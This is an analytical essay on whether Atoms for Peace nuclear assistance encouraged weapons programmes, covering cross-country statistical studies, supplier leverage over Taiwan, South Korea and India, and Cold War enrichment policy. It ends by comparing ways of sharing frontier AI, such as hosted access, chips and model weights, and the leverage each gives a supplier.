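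Some of Lavoy's evidence is weaker than it looks. He also names Argentina and Brazil, along with Pakistan, as countries where the United States created an appetite for nuclear research. If so, the rules in Argentina and Brazil helped to stop work that Atoms for Peace had encouraged. American pressure was much of the reason Taiwan and South Korea held back, and both were allies that depended on the United States. Lavoy also points out that the world has far fewer nuclear powers than officials once feared. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara predicted that eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years, and only two of them, China and Israel, did. But Atoms for Peace had already been running for nearly a decade when McNamara made that forecast, so the forecast cannot show what would have happened without the programme.

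Weiss is right that the aid sped up weapons programmes, most clearly in India. Lavoy is probably right that many governments would have refused a treaty that offered only prohibitions, and that aid helped get inspectors into countries that had no other reason to admit them. Neither point settles whether the United States could have secured the rules without sharing so much technology.

The United States did not make inspection a condition when it sold India heavy water in 1956, but there is some evidence that India would have agreed to it. India did object to safeguards. In May 1955 Bhabha turned down a standard American research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the main safeguards, which he called "onerous" and close to an insult. The United States refused to sell him one on those terms. But in 1963 India accepted inspections at Tarapur because the American offer came with a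 cheap loan, even though France was offering reactors without inspections.

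## What comparisons across countries show about nuclear help and weapons

The histories of India, Israel and Pakistan can't show whether foreign help made bombs more likely in general, because they leave out the countries that got help and never tried to build a bomb. Denmark, Greece, Peru and Portugal, for example, all had research reactors. Since the 2000s, political scientists have tried to include such countries by comparing well over a hundred states year by year.

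The four most important studies seem to reach conflicting conclusions, but they measure different things. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) counts agreements on civil nuclear cooperation. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) considers only help with the most dangerous steps, such as reprocessing. A 2014 article by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow covers the IAEA's own aid projects. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) examines whether countries that build nuclear power stations go on to seek weapons.

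| Study | What it counts | Main period | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements between pairs of countries | 1950–2000 | Starting a weapons programme; acquiring a bomb |
| Kroenig | Help with bomb design, bomb material, enrichment or reprocessing | 1945–2000 | Acquiring a bomb |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA aid projects on uranium, fuel and reactors | 1972–2000 | Having a weapons programme under way |
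| Miller | Power reactors in operation or under construction | 1954–2000 | Starting a weapons programme |

Miller also made a simpler comparison of which programmes ended in a bomb. Strictly speaking, he did not measure help, because his data include power reactors regardless of who built them and exclude research reactors, the main American export of the 1950s.

### Exploring, starting and acquiring

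A government explores nuclear weapons if it seriously considers building them but takes no major steps. It starts a programme, or "pursues" weapons, when it takes a more definite step, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing equipment with no civil use. Miller took these definitions from data compiled by the political scientist Christopher Way. In Kroenig's data, a country acquires the bomb when it first explodes a device or, if it doesn't test straight away, when it first assembles a deliverable weapon.

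Nuclear help could easily affect whether a country starts a weapons programme but not whether it finishes one. Trained physicists and a working reactor make a programme look cheaper, so they might tempt a government into starting one. To finish it, the government needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and training alone doesn't supply either. Many countries stop before building a bomb, as Sweden and Switzerland did after exploring weapons. Miller counts 17 countries that have had weapons programmes since 1954, and seven of them acquired a bomb.

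### Countries that want bombs may ask for more help

All these comparisons face a selection problem. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 countries secretly want a bomb, and 40% of those 20 will start a weapons programme whether or not they get nuclear help, while none of the other 80 will. Governments that want a bomb are also keener to get help, so 15 of the 20 receive it, compared with 20 of the other 80. Of the 35 countries with help, 6 (17%) start a programme, compared with 2 (3%) of the 65 without it. Countries with help are more than five times as likely to start a programme, even though help has no effect in this example.

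A researcher who knew which governments wanted bombs could limit the comparison to those 20. Of the 15 that received help, 6 started a weapons programme, as did 2 of the 5 that received none, so the rate was 40% in both groups. In practice, researchers have to infer which governments wanted bombs from indirect signs, such as a history of military disputes, a long-running rivalry or the lack of a nuclear-armed ally.

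The bias can also run the other way if suppliers turn down countries they suspect. Suppose they help only 2 of the 20 countries that want a bomb and 40 of the other 80, and that help raises the chance of a programme from one in three to one in two among countries that want a bomb. Then 1 of the 42 countries with help starts a programme (2%), compared with 6 of the 58 without (10%), so help appears to lower the risk even though it raises it.

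It isn't obvious which bias is larger. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012), argues that governments use nuclear aid to improve relations with allies, limit their adversaries' influence and gain access to oil. If so, suppliers were not choosing the countries least likely to want a bomb, and may even have favoured those more likely to want one, since useful allies often have dangerous neighbours.

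### Starting a programme

Fuhrmann found that countries with more civil nuclear agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that help lowers the cost of a programme and that a threatened government is more likely to take advantage of this. He found the same pattern even for help that suppliers regard as innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. He stopped following countries once they had started a programme, so help they sought afterwards could not inflate the result, but help they sought while deciding whether to start one still could.

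Another difficulty is that signing an agreement doesn't always mean receiving help. Miller counts more than twenty countries that signed agreements related to nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. A country can get help without building anything, for example by sending students abroad. But a count of agreements partly measures a government's interest in nuclear technology, and that interest might lead to both agreements and weapons.

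Brown and Kaplow tried to deal with this by separating the IAEA's projects on uranium mining, fuel and reactors from its projects in medicine, farming and industry. A government that simply liked nuclear technology should ask for more of both, so their model accounted for the second group of projects and for whether the country generated nuclear electricity. Fuel and reactor projects were still linked to weapons programmes. An increase from the average of 0.7 such projects in a given year to an unusually high 4.1 raised the estimated chance of having a weapons programme about fivefold, from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country with Iran's characteristics in 2000, the same increase added 12 percentage points.

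Brown and Kaplow's main measure counts every year in which a programme was running, so part of the link could come from governments that already had programmes and then sought help. To check this, they tested starting and continuing a programme separately. Projects three years earlier were still linked to starting a programme, though only at a looser standard of proof than researchers normally accept, and were not linked to continuing one. This suggests that help came first in at least some cases, but a government planning ahead might well ask for help with uranium prospecting three years before it formally approves a bomb.

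Brown and Kaplow also found that, once they included the IAEA's projects, the agreements between countries that Fuhrmann had counted no longer made a clear difference. This is weak evidence against Fuhrmann because their data begin in 1972, when the United States had already been exporting reactors for more than 15 years and India was two years from its first nuclear test.

Miller's raw figures depend heavily on whether reactors under construction are counted. In countries with a power reactor running, the chance of starting a weapons programme in any one year was 0.17%, slightly lower than the 0.25% in other countries. When he also counted reactors under construction, the chance was higher in countries with reactors, at 0.51% against 0.20%. That 0.51% works out to four programmes in 780 yearly observations of countries with a reactor running or being built. One of the four was Iran's, which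 began when Iran had suspended work on its reactor. When Miller left Iran out, the difference was no longer close to statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

Countries with power reactors are also richer and more industrial, which would make a bomb easier to build anyway. Miller ran nine statistical models with different measures of nuclear energy and different controls for wealth, industry and politics. None showed that energy programmes had a clear effect on whether countries started weapons programmes, and in seven of them countries with energy programmes were, if anything, less likely to do so. In the model that counted reactors under construction and controlled for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the estimated odds by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. Miller deliberately did not control for factors such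 as nuclear agreements and the number of nuclear scientists, because an energy programme might lead to weapons through them, and controlling for them would have hidden that effect.

With so few programmes to study, the data can't distinguish well between no effect and a moderate one, as Miller partly concedes, so they don't prove that power reactors are harmless. They do count against the old fear that power stations commonly lead to weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built or began building power reactors without pursuing weapons. The energy programme came before the weapons programme in only five countries, and of these only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began.

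### Acquiring a bomb

Kroenig found a much stronger link between nuclear help and weapons. He identified twelve countries that had received what he calls sensitive assistance, which means help designing or building a bomb, a significant quantity of bomb-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Three of the twelve, China, Israel and Pakistan, had acquired the bomb by 2000, compared with only six of the well over a hundred other countries. North Korea, another recipient, acquired it later.

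Kroenig estimated that a country that had received sensitive assistance was about eight times as likely to acquire a bomb in a given year as a similar country that had not, after controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, those with assistance were about four times as likely to succeed. The second figure is better evidence of the assistance's effect, because many countries in the first comparison never wanted a bomb.

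To deal with selection, Kroenig also paired each observation of a country that had received assistance with the most similar observation of a country that had not. The estimate rose to about 13 times. Pairing can only balance what the researcher has measured, and Kroenig could not measure a leader's private determination to get a bomb. The Soviet Union, France and China gave the help knowing roughly what it was for, so determination probably accounts for some of the effect.

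The estimates are also very imprecise. Based on the margins of error Kroenig reports, the 95% range is about 2 to 28 for the figure of eight, and less than 2 to more than 90 for the figure of 13. He notes that dropping any one of China, Israel or Pakistan from the data didn't change the conclusion, but that when he dropped any two of them, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Even the list of recipients involves judgement. Kroenig leaves out India, which bought plans for its reprocessing plant from an American company and would strengthen his result. He also leaves out Yugoslavia, which would weaken it because the country received reprocessing technology from abroad but never built a bomb. His rules may justify both omissions, for example because India's supplier was a company and not a government, but with three successes among twelve recipients, each decision about whom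 to include can noticeably affect the result.

Kroenig's list includes no American transfers because he deliberately left out research reactors, reactor fuel and training. When he tested help with building research or power reactors separately, countries that had received it were less likely to acquire the bomb in every model, and the difference was statistically significant in some. He suggested that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries give up weapons in return for civil help, might be working.

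That is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann, who found that every kind of civil help made countries more likely both to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb. In *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as Fuhrmann's article, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) challenged the article and Fuhrmann responded, but the disagreement continued. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that another political scientist, Philipp Bleek, could not confirm either Fuhrmann's result or Kroenig's. In some of Bleek's models, civil help was associated with a lower chance of acquiring weapons. Bleek did not believe that help could have this effect and suspected that he had left out an important factor.

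The results may conflict partly because the studies measured nuclear help differently. Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever received help with a reactor, while Fuhrmann counted agreements, so only Fuhrmann's test distinguishes a country with one small reactor from a country with ten suppliers. Suppliers' caution could explain the negative result, as in the example where they turned down most of the countries that wanted a bomb. The treaty explanation is possible too, but a negative correlation isn't enough to establish it.

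Miller's comparison of success rates covers too few countries to settle whether having an energy programme affects a country's chances of getting a bomb. Of the nine countries that had both an energy programme and a weapons programme, four acquired a bomb (44%). Of the eight with only a weapons programme, three did (38%). North Korea could go in either group, because a foreign consortium briefly worked on power reactors there before its first test. Moving it from the second group to the first changes the rates to 50% and 29%.

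### How help might hold a weapons programme back

Nuclear help could also hinder a weapons programme, even if it makes a bomb technically easier to build. Miller argues that an energy programme attracts attention because it gives intelligence agencies reactors and foreign contracts to watch, and inspectors are usually present. He tested this on 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of the assessments of countries with power reactors built or under way, compared with 52% for other countries.

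But they also overestimated it far more often, in 48% of assessments compared with 15%. About a third of assessments were correct in each group. American analysts seem to have been more suspicious of countries with reactors without being better informed about them. Suspicion can still slow a weapons programme by prompting governments to act. Among countries pursuing weapons, those with an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29% of years, and those without one in 9%.

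Hymans argues, more surprisingly, that foreign cooperation can damage a weapons effort from inside by changing what scientists want. Most comparisons instead assume that a country gains whatever its supplier gives. Through cooperation, foreign laboratories learn who the best scientists are, and those scientists learn what jobs they could have elsewhere. Some leave. Others stay but have an international reputation to protect, and secret weapons work doesn't help it because they can't publish the work and their colleagues abroad disapprove of it. Since they could leave, they are also freer to complain. Managers then stop trusting their best people, and the programme may collapse.

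Hymans tested the idea on Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito, who governed until 1980. Yugoslavia looked like a country where help should have led to a bomb. It had a large army and a fast-growing industrial economy, and in 1964 American officials named it among eleven countries that could build nuclear weapons or soon would be able to. The United States, the Soviet Union and European governments helped it generously when controls were weak. It received three research reactors and the reprocessing technology, and was one of only seven countries to get all three main forms of American aid: a reactor grant, a grant for research and equipment, and money and technical assistance. The standard datasets all record at least 15 years of some kind of weapons activity. Hymans concludes that foreign ties made Yugoslavia's scientists more likely to object or leave, and that this hastened the programme's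 collapse.

The mechanism is believable, and it's a useful reminder that not every trained scientist is a gain for a weapons programme. It is harder to show that Yugoslavia ended up further from a bomb than it would have been without help, because without the reactors and foreign training it would have had fewer good nuclear scientists to lose. Hymans says that help and bad management did the damage together, and we can't tell from one country how much each contributed. He limits the argument mainly to poorly run programmes in developing countries, and exempts giants such as India and China, which can lose many scientists and still have enough. His argument therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that civil help sped up India's bomb.

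### Few bombs and many explanations

Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. Kroenig's data count each country once per year, which gives 5,901 observations, but at most nine of them can record a country acquiring a bomb. Miller notes that researchers have nevertheless published more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of the spread of nuclear weapons. With so few cases to explain, some of those predictors are almost certainly flukes.

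The measures of what countries could already do on their own are weak too. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, repeats the criticism that one widely used index of nuclear capability rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001. Brown and Kaplow used that index as a control. If it doesn't accurately measure how capable a country already was, their estimate of the effect of foreign help may include some of the effect of the country's own skills.

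The studies most strongly support the claim that help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design makes a country more likely to acquire a bomb. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but the direction makes sense because making the fissile material is the hardest step. The effect also appears among countries that had already decided to try to build a bomb. Still, McKinney counts 31 countries that have had some ability to enrich or reprocess, at least in a laboratory, and about two-thirds of them never built a bomb.

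The evidence on training and research reactors, which made up most of Atoms for Peace, is much weaker. Fuhrmann's finding that they encourage threatened governments to start weapons programmes is plausible and fits parts of the case histories. But other tests suggest the opposite effect on whether countries acquire a bomb, and no test can fully separate the effect of help from the reasons for seeking or giving it. Training and research reactors seem more likely to have modestly increased the number of weapons programmes started than to have had no effect. There is no good evidence that power reactors caused even a modest increase.

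These categories also hide large differences between reactors. Kroenig's definition leaves out CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test, and a count of agreements or reactors gives CIRUS the same weight as a 1-megawatt training reactor.

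## What happened when nuclear supply was withheld

Refusing to send more fuel was a weak threat against the owner of a small research reactor, which might run for years on one load. Power stations gave the supplier more leverage, because most need fresh fuel about once a year and the owner of an idle one still has loans to repay. Until 1975 the United States was practically the only source of uranium enrichment for light-water reactors, the most common type in nuclear power stations.

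Each time a supplier withholds supply, its other customers learn that they could be next. Those with enough money can line up a second supplier, stockpile fuel or build an enrichment plant, which leaves the supplier with less leverage over them. Industrial countries can do this most easily, and they may also start selling fuel and technology themselves, perhaps on looser terms.

### Taiwan and South Korea

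In 1972 the CIA concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. Taiwan had bought the same model of research reactor from Canada as India's CIRUS, and the CIA thought the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two bombs a year. Taiwan still needed a way to separate the plutonium. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, uses declassified cables to trace how American officials kept Taiwan from getting one.

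In 1973 Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French companies. Visiting American officials warned that Taiwan was putting nuclear cooperation at risk, and the foreign minister said the plan had been dropped. By 1976 the State Department had evidence of a new, secret effort to get the technology. The American ambassador raised this with the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, and Taiwan promised in writing to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Within four months the department learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing. An inspector, probably from the IAEA, then found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover.

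In March 1977 the Carter administration made much broader demands. It told Taiwan to suspend operation of the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States, end all work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water, and avoid anything else that Washington judged useful for a bomb. Chiang gave in the next month. The institute stopped the reactor, telling most of its staff that this was routine maintenance, and closed the laboratory where it could have separated plutonium. In 1978 American officials voiced new suspicions, this time about enrichment. Chiang, by then president, complained that they treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he promised again not to develop nuclear weapons.

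Fuel was only part of the reason Chiang tolerated it. American companies had supplied all of Taiwan's power reactors, but Taiwan also relied on the United States for protection against China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), Chiang knew that Carter was negotiating to recognise Beijing, which would end official ties with Taiwan but leave it dependent on American security guarantees and arms sales. The cables that Burr describes contain open threats to nuclear cooperation but not to defence, although several of the most important messages were still secret when he wrote. American officials may not have needed to threaten Taiwan's defence openly. As American protection weakened, Taiwan also had more reason to want a bomb. In January 1979 a senior official argued at a defence symposium, against much opposition, that Taiwan needed nuclear weapons.

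Taiwan kept its promises only as long as the Americans kept checking. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, whom the CIA had recruited, disappeared with his family. American officials then visited the institute and found a new shielded room of the kind used to separate plutonium, though Taiwan had not yet separated any. The Reagan administration made Taiwan dismantle the room and shut down the reactor.

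South Korea gave way under similar pressure. President Park Chung-hee began a weapons effort in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. By most accounts, American officials warned that South Korea could lose loans and export licences for its power reactors, and that the alliance was at stake. Park could not ignore the warning, because about 40,000 American troops were still in the country. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant early the next year. But in 2004 it admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and later enriched a little uranium, both without telling inspectors.

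### Offering help in return for promises

A supplier can also use its leverage before it has supplied anything. In *Supply to Deny*, the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that nuclear assistance has done far more to prevent the spread of weapons than recent research suggests. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers would help only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements. In her case studies, the prospect of nuclear technology helped persuade governments to join these agreements, especially the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She argues that a member also has more to lose if it later decides to build a bomb.

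Egypt seems to fit this argument. In 1974 the United States signed a provisional contract to supply it with fuel, provided the two governments first reached a cooperation agreement. By early 1981 Egypt had ratified the treaty and the two governments had drafted an agreement. But a government that joins the treaty to get reactors may never have wanted a bomb very much, so joining is weaker evidence of success than the closure of Taiwan's laboratory.

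### The 1974 halt in enrichment contracts

In 1974 the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders because demand had exceeded its capacity, not because of concerns about weapons. In March 1975 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Atomic Energy Commission had begun requiring customers to sign ten-year contracts eight years before the first delivery, with a deadline of 30 June 1974 for those that would need fuel sooner. At the end of May the commission's Brussels office expected western European orders for seven reactors, but orders for 33 had arrived by the deadline, partly because the oil crisis had sped up nuclear plans. Signed and pending contracts worldwide then covered 364,000 megawatts of reactors, while the commission's three plants could serve at most 320,000.

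The commission stopped signing contracts on 9 June, except with Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel. In August it gave firm contracts to all 15 waiting American reactors and to 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 got contracts that would take effect only if American regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel, which would reduce the demand for enriched uranium. Nixon promised to supply these customers in any case. The commission had no spare plant, so it could back his promise only with a stockpile and the hope that private companies would build new capacity. It then took no new orders for about four years.

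The shortage reflected contracts more than actual need for fuel. In a transcript in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing By DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), William Voigt, who ran the Energy Department's enrichment business, agreed that, given the forecasts for nuclear power, customers could not have used fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. In 1975 the government had let them postpone or cancel orders without charge. The United States had therefore alarmed its foreign customers to ration capacity that many of them would not need, and it had gained no concession on weapons.

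Brazil was one of the countries waiting for a contract. On 27 June 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany that, according to Gall (1976), covered every stage of the nuclear industry, from prospecting for uranium to manufacturing reactor parts. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) concluded that doubts about American fuel strongly influenced Brazil's choice, along with its wish for a nuclear industry and energy independence. But the agreement included enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States refused to export, so Brazil might have gone to West Germany even without the halt. The German enrichment process never worked on a commercial scale, and Brazil's navy later developed centrifuges outside international inspection.

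### New conditions on old agreements

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 tightened the terms of American supply. After a transition of up to two years, countries without nuclear weapons would need full-scope safeguards to receive American reactors or fuel. They had to promise not to use American supplies in any nuclear explosive, including a "peaceful" one, and to get American consent before reprocessing American fuel. New agreements would extend the right of consent to any fuel used in an American-supplied reactor, whoever had made it, and would let the United States demand its exports back from a country that tested a nuclear device.

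Congress told the president to seek these terms in existing agreements too. The United States had agreements with 25 countries, Euratom and the IAEA, but by early 1981 it had revised only those with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA. None of these partners was a major worry. Many of the others already met the most important new condition, full-scope safeguards, but disliked being asked to accept more American control over reprocessing.

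Euratom resisted most openly. The Act gave it 30 days to agree to renegotiate, and when it refused, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing exports to its members on 9 April 1978. The commission lifted the ban on 20 July, after Euratom offered to "discuss" its agreements. Almost three years later, Euratom still had not agreed to anything it called negotiations, and the president was exempting it from the rule one year at a time. The GAO concluded that such bans might be of limited use in getting reluctant partners to negotiate.

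The U.S. Congress had also declared in the Act that it wanted to confirm American reliability as a supplier, but some customers concluded the opposite. The Department of Energy (1979) reported that a West German utility had ended its contract for one reactor mainly because it feared delays in getting export licences under the Act. The utility had no complaint about the department's own performance. By July 1979, customers had ended contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish one, worth about $1 billion in total.

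Voigt thought American enrichment was $20 to $30 cheaper per unit than the European alternatives, at a price of about $89. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needed about 100,000 units a year, so switching would cost its owner an extra $2 million to $3 million a year, which was cheap insurance for a plant that cost hundreds of millions. But Voigt conceded that the West German government had also pressed its utilities to buy from Urenco, a company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Cancelled or delayed reactors explained some of the other lost contracts, so the Act was not the only cause of the losses.

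### Fuel for Tarapur

The Tarapur dispute tested whether the United States would enforce its new rules. In a 1963 agreement, the United States had promised to supply fuel for the Tarapur power station, near Bombay, until 1993, and India had accepted inspections there. The Act now required inspections at all of India's nuclear plants, which India refused. India argued that withholding the fuel would break the 1963 agreement.

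India applied for two shipments, in September 1978 and August 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that it could not make the findings the law required, and it made no recommendation for or against the exports. That left the decision to President Carter, who authorised 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in June 1980 (Carter, 1980, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*). The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop the shipments, but the Senate upheld them 48 to 46.

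The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had changed American priorities. In the Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980), a State Department official cited the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran as a major reason for wanting closer ties with India. The invasion also led the United States to offer Pakistan the aid it had cut off in April 1979 over Pakistan's imports of enrichment equipment.

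Carter's decision only postponed the problem, because future shipments would still need either full-scope safeguards or another presidential waiver. The conference paper *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* describes how, by late 1979, Washington had settled on France as an alternative supplier that would keep the Soviet Union out. President Reagan took up this solution with Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1982, and India and France announced their deal that November, according to ThePrint. India kept its power station running without accepting full-scope safeguards, and the United States broke neither its own law nor its promise.

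The two governments also disagreed about what their agreement allowed India to do with the plutonium in the used fuel, just as they had disagreed about the terms for the heavy water for CIRUS. India said it could extract the plutonium and, once the agreement ended in 1993, use it for any purpose. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, which argues the American side, maintained that the United States could forbid the extraction and that India's obligations would outlast the fuel supply.

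India could hold out because it needed little foreign help by then. Canada had ended its nuclear cooperation after the 1974 test, and India finished a half-built Canadian-designed reactor in Rajasthan by itself. The cut-off delayed that reactor by years but did not make India give up its weapons option.

### Rival suppliers

Europe would probably have built its own enrichment plants even if the United States had never interrupted supply. According to Lay, France already had two pilot plants in 1959 and was trying to buy centrifuges from West Germany. By early 1974, Urenco and the French-led group Eurodif were firming up plans for large plants. The GAO cited those plans as one reason European utilities showed little interest in American contracts in March 1974, three months before the halt. Several European countries had also signed up for Soviet enrichment, and the 1973 Arab oil embargo had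 made governments wary of depending on one source for any kind of energy.

Reactor sales followed a similar course. American companies supplied 86% of the reactor capacity exported in the non-communist world from 1970 to 1973, 45% from 1974 to 1977 and 39% from 1978 to 1980. Most of the decline came before the 1978 Act, and the share had already fallen to 60% in 1973. France, West Germany, Italy and Japan had built up their nuclear industries partly with technology licensed from American companies, and some of those companies then had to compete with their former customers.

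American policy probably sped up this change. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law article, says that American policies hastened the loss of the American monopoly, though it calls that loss perhaps inevitable. Once the United States stopped taking new orders, new customers could turn only to Europe or the Soviet Union, and the 1978 Act gave existing customers a reason to follow. By 1981 the GAO expected that foreign plants could meet all the foreign demand then under American contract by the middle of the decade. It saw one advantage in this, which was that a country with several suppliers to choose from would find it harder to justify building its own enrichment plant.

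### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

With more suppliers in the market, a government that set strict terms could lose buyers to other countries. Officials had foreseen this by 1959, when the world had a surplus of uranium and every major producer outside the Soviet bloc except France was willing to require safeguards if all the others did. India's test and the Brazilian deal made the need for common rules more urgent, and the main suppliers began meeting in London in 1975.

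By 1977, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had 15 members, including France and the Soviet Union. That year it agreed to publish guidelines calling for safeguards on exports and for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. France announced that it would stop exporting reprocessing technology, which closed off the source South Korea had tried to use. But the guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards, so France could supply Tarapur without breaking them.

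The group did not meet between 1978 and 1981, and some recipients were hostile to what they saw as a cartel. In 1980 the United States tried and failed to get members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to endorse full-scope safeguards as a condition of all new supply. The group adopted that condition only in 1992, 14 years after Congress did. In 2008 it exempted India from the condition at the request of the United States.

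### When leverage held

American pressure worked best on governments that relied on the United States for both nuclear supplies and defence. French companies had been willing to sell reprocessing technology to Taiwan and South Korea, so a lack of other sellers can't fully explain why the two governments gave way. Their need for American protection made it dangerous to accept the French offers. Most Euratom members also relied on American protection, through NATO, but they had other sources of fuel, and the United States was unlikely to weaken NATO over reprocessing. India didn't need American protection, and it no longer needed American fuel once France agreed to supply it instead.

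Settling the terms before supply began also helped. Peru and Morocco accepted the 1978 conditions in new agreements, and American officials knew of no country that had given up on cooperation after seeing the conditions, although Israel put off an agreement. Peru and Morocco were easy cases because both had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had small nuclear programmes. Existing partners were harder to persuade. Some objected to the conditions, especially American control over reprocessing, and some also resented what they saw as an American attempt to rewrite the rules alone. The Energy Department wanted to give customers more certainty by matching its five-year fuel commitments with five-year export licences.

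Even the allies that had given way took precautions. South Korea went on buying American reactors but insisted on the right to cancel if export licences came late. Taiwan had bought its first six reactors from American firms. In late 1980 it invited foreign companies to bid for the next two, and asked each bidder's government to guarantee the export licences and 40 years of uranium enrichment.

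## Ways to share frontier AI and the proposals that draw on Atoms for Peace

The United States lost its leverage over a nuclear recipient when the recipient could carry on without more American supplies. India no longer needed them for its bomb once it had a working reactor, its own uranium and a plutonium plant. How soon an AI recipient could reach the same point depends on what the supplier shares, which could range from answers sent over a network to a full copy of a model.

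### Six forms of sharing

Under hosted access, the recipient's ministries, hospitals and companies keep the model's answers and any software they build around it, but never get the weights. They could also try distillation, which means training their own model on the answers to give it some of the same abilities. The closest nuclear equivalent would have been for the United States to keep its reactors at home and sell the electricity to other countries.

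Hosted access can be slow or unavailable when demand is high, so a supplier might reserve computing capacity for a recipient country. If the contract covers the capacity itself, and not just the use of one model, the recipient can train its own models on the supplier's chips and keep the results.

A supplier could also run its model in a secured data centre inside the recipient country. Medical records and other sensitive data could then stay under local law. But the chips and the model's weights would also be in the country, within reach of the local police. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and an attacker inside the building could try to steal the decrypted weights.

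Chips sold outright can train or run any model their owner can get. A recipient with a copy of the weights can train away the model's safeguards. It can also pass the weights on, so one careless recipient could make the model available to everyone. A vote on what the supplier trains and releases provides no technology, but it is the only form of sharing that gives recipients power over those decisions.

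| Form | What the recipient can do | What it can copy or keep | What the supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model within the supplier's rules | Answers, its own software, perhaps a distilled imitation | All use, almost at once |
| Reserved computing capacity | Count on a fixed amount of use; train models if the contract allows | The same, plus any models it trains | The capacity, almost at once |
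| Secured data centre in the recipient country | Use the model locally and keep data in the country | The building and, if it seizes them, the chips; the weights only if it defeats the security | Decryption keys, updates, staff and replacement chips |
| Exported chips | Train and run any model it can get | The chips | Later chips, repairs and software updates |
| Copy of the weights | Run and change the model | The model, permanently | Newer versions |
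| Vote on training and release | Help make decisions or block them | What it learns about the supplier's plans | The vote, if the supplier is willing to break the agreement |

A fuel cut-off could take years to affect a small research reactor, whereas an AI supplier can end hosted access in an afternoon. Exported chips keep working for years, but newer ones outperform them, so an owner cut off from new chips falls behind gradually. Model weights keep working indefinitely but become outdated.

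A cautious government should therefore least want to depend on the forms of sharing that are safest for the supplier, and the American cut-offs of 2026 gave a real example of the risk. A secured data centre in the recipient country partly solves this problem because each side holds something the other needs. The recipient could seize the chips, but it would get little use out of the model without the supplier's keys and updates. This mutual dependence might make both governments slower to break the deal, if the security holds.

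### What a supplier could ask for in return

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three broad ways to spread the gains from AI. A leading country could share the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and trained people; access to finished systems; or the money those systems earn. Some advocates of sharing want faster growth in poorer countries, and some want those countries to have a say in how AI develops. Leading governments may want allies, markets or support for their rules.

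These motives favour different forms of sharing. Money or hosted access could raise incomes in a country that has no influence over AI, while a government that wants independence needs its own chips and engineers. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful countries could use sharing to coerce weaker ones. They observe that this looks like a drawback to people who want recipients to be independent, but may look like an advantage to a government pursuing its own foreign policy. The officials who planned Atoms for Peace would have recognised the view that such leverage is an advantage.

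They also warn that a sharing programme may be redundant. Most countries can already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The United States had almost no competition as a seller of enriched uranium in the 1950s, so it could attach conditions to everything it sold. A government has no reason to promise anything in return for a service that its citizens can buy themselves. To get promises, a supplier would have to offer something the market doesn't, such as guaranteed capacity, a much lower price or a model not on general sale.

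With an offer of that kind, Washington could trade monitored access to its best models for commitments. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying benefits to compliance with safety protocols. A recipient might promise to secure its data centres, regulate its own developers or refrain from training frontier models. Hosted access suits this trade because the supplier can monitor the traffic and cut off a country that breaks its commitments. But the traffic shows only how the recipient uses the supplier's model. The supplier can't see whether the recipient is training a rival model on other computers, just as inspectors at Iraq's declared reactors couldn't see the buildings next door.

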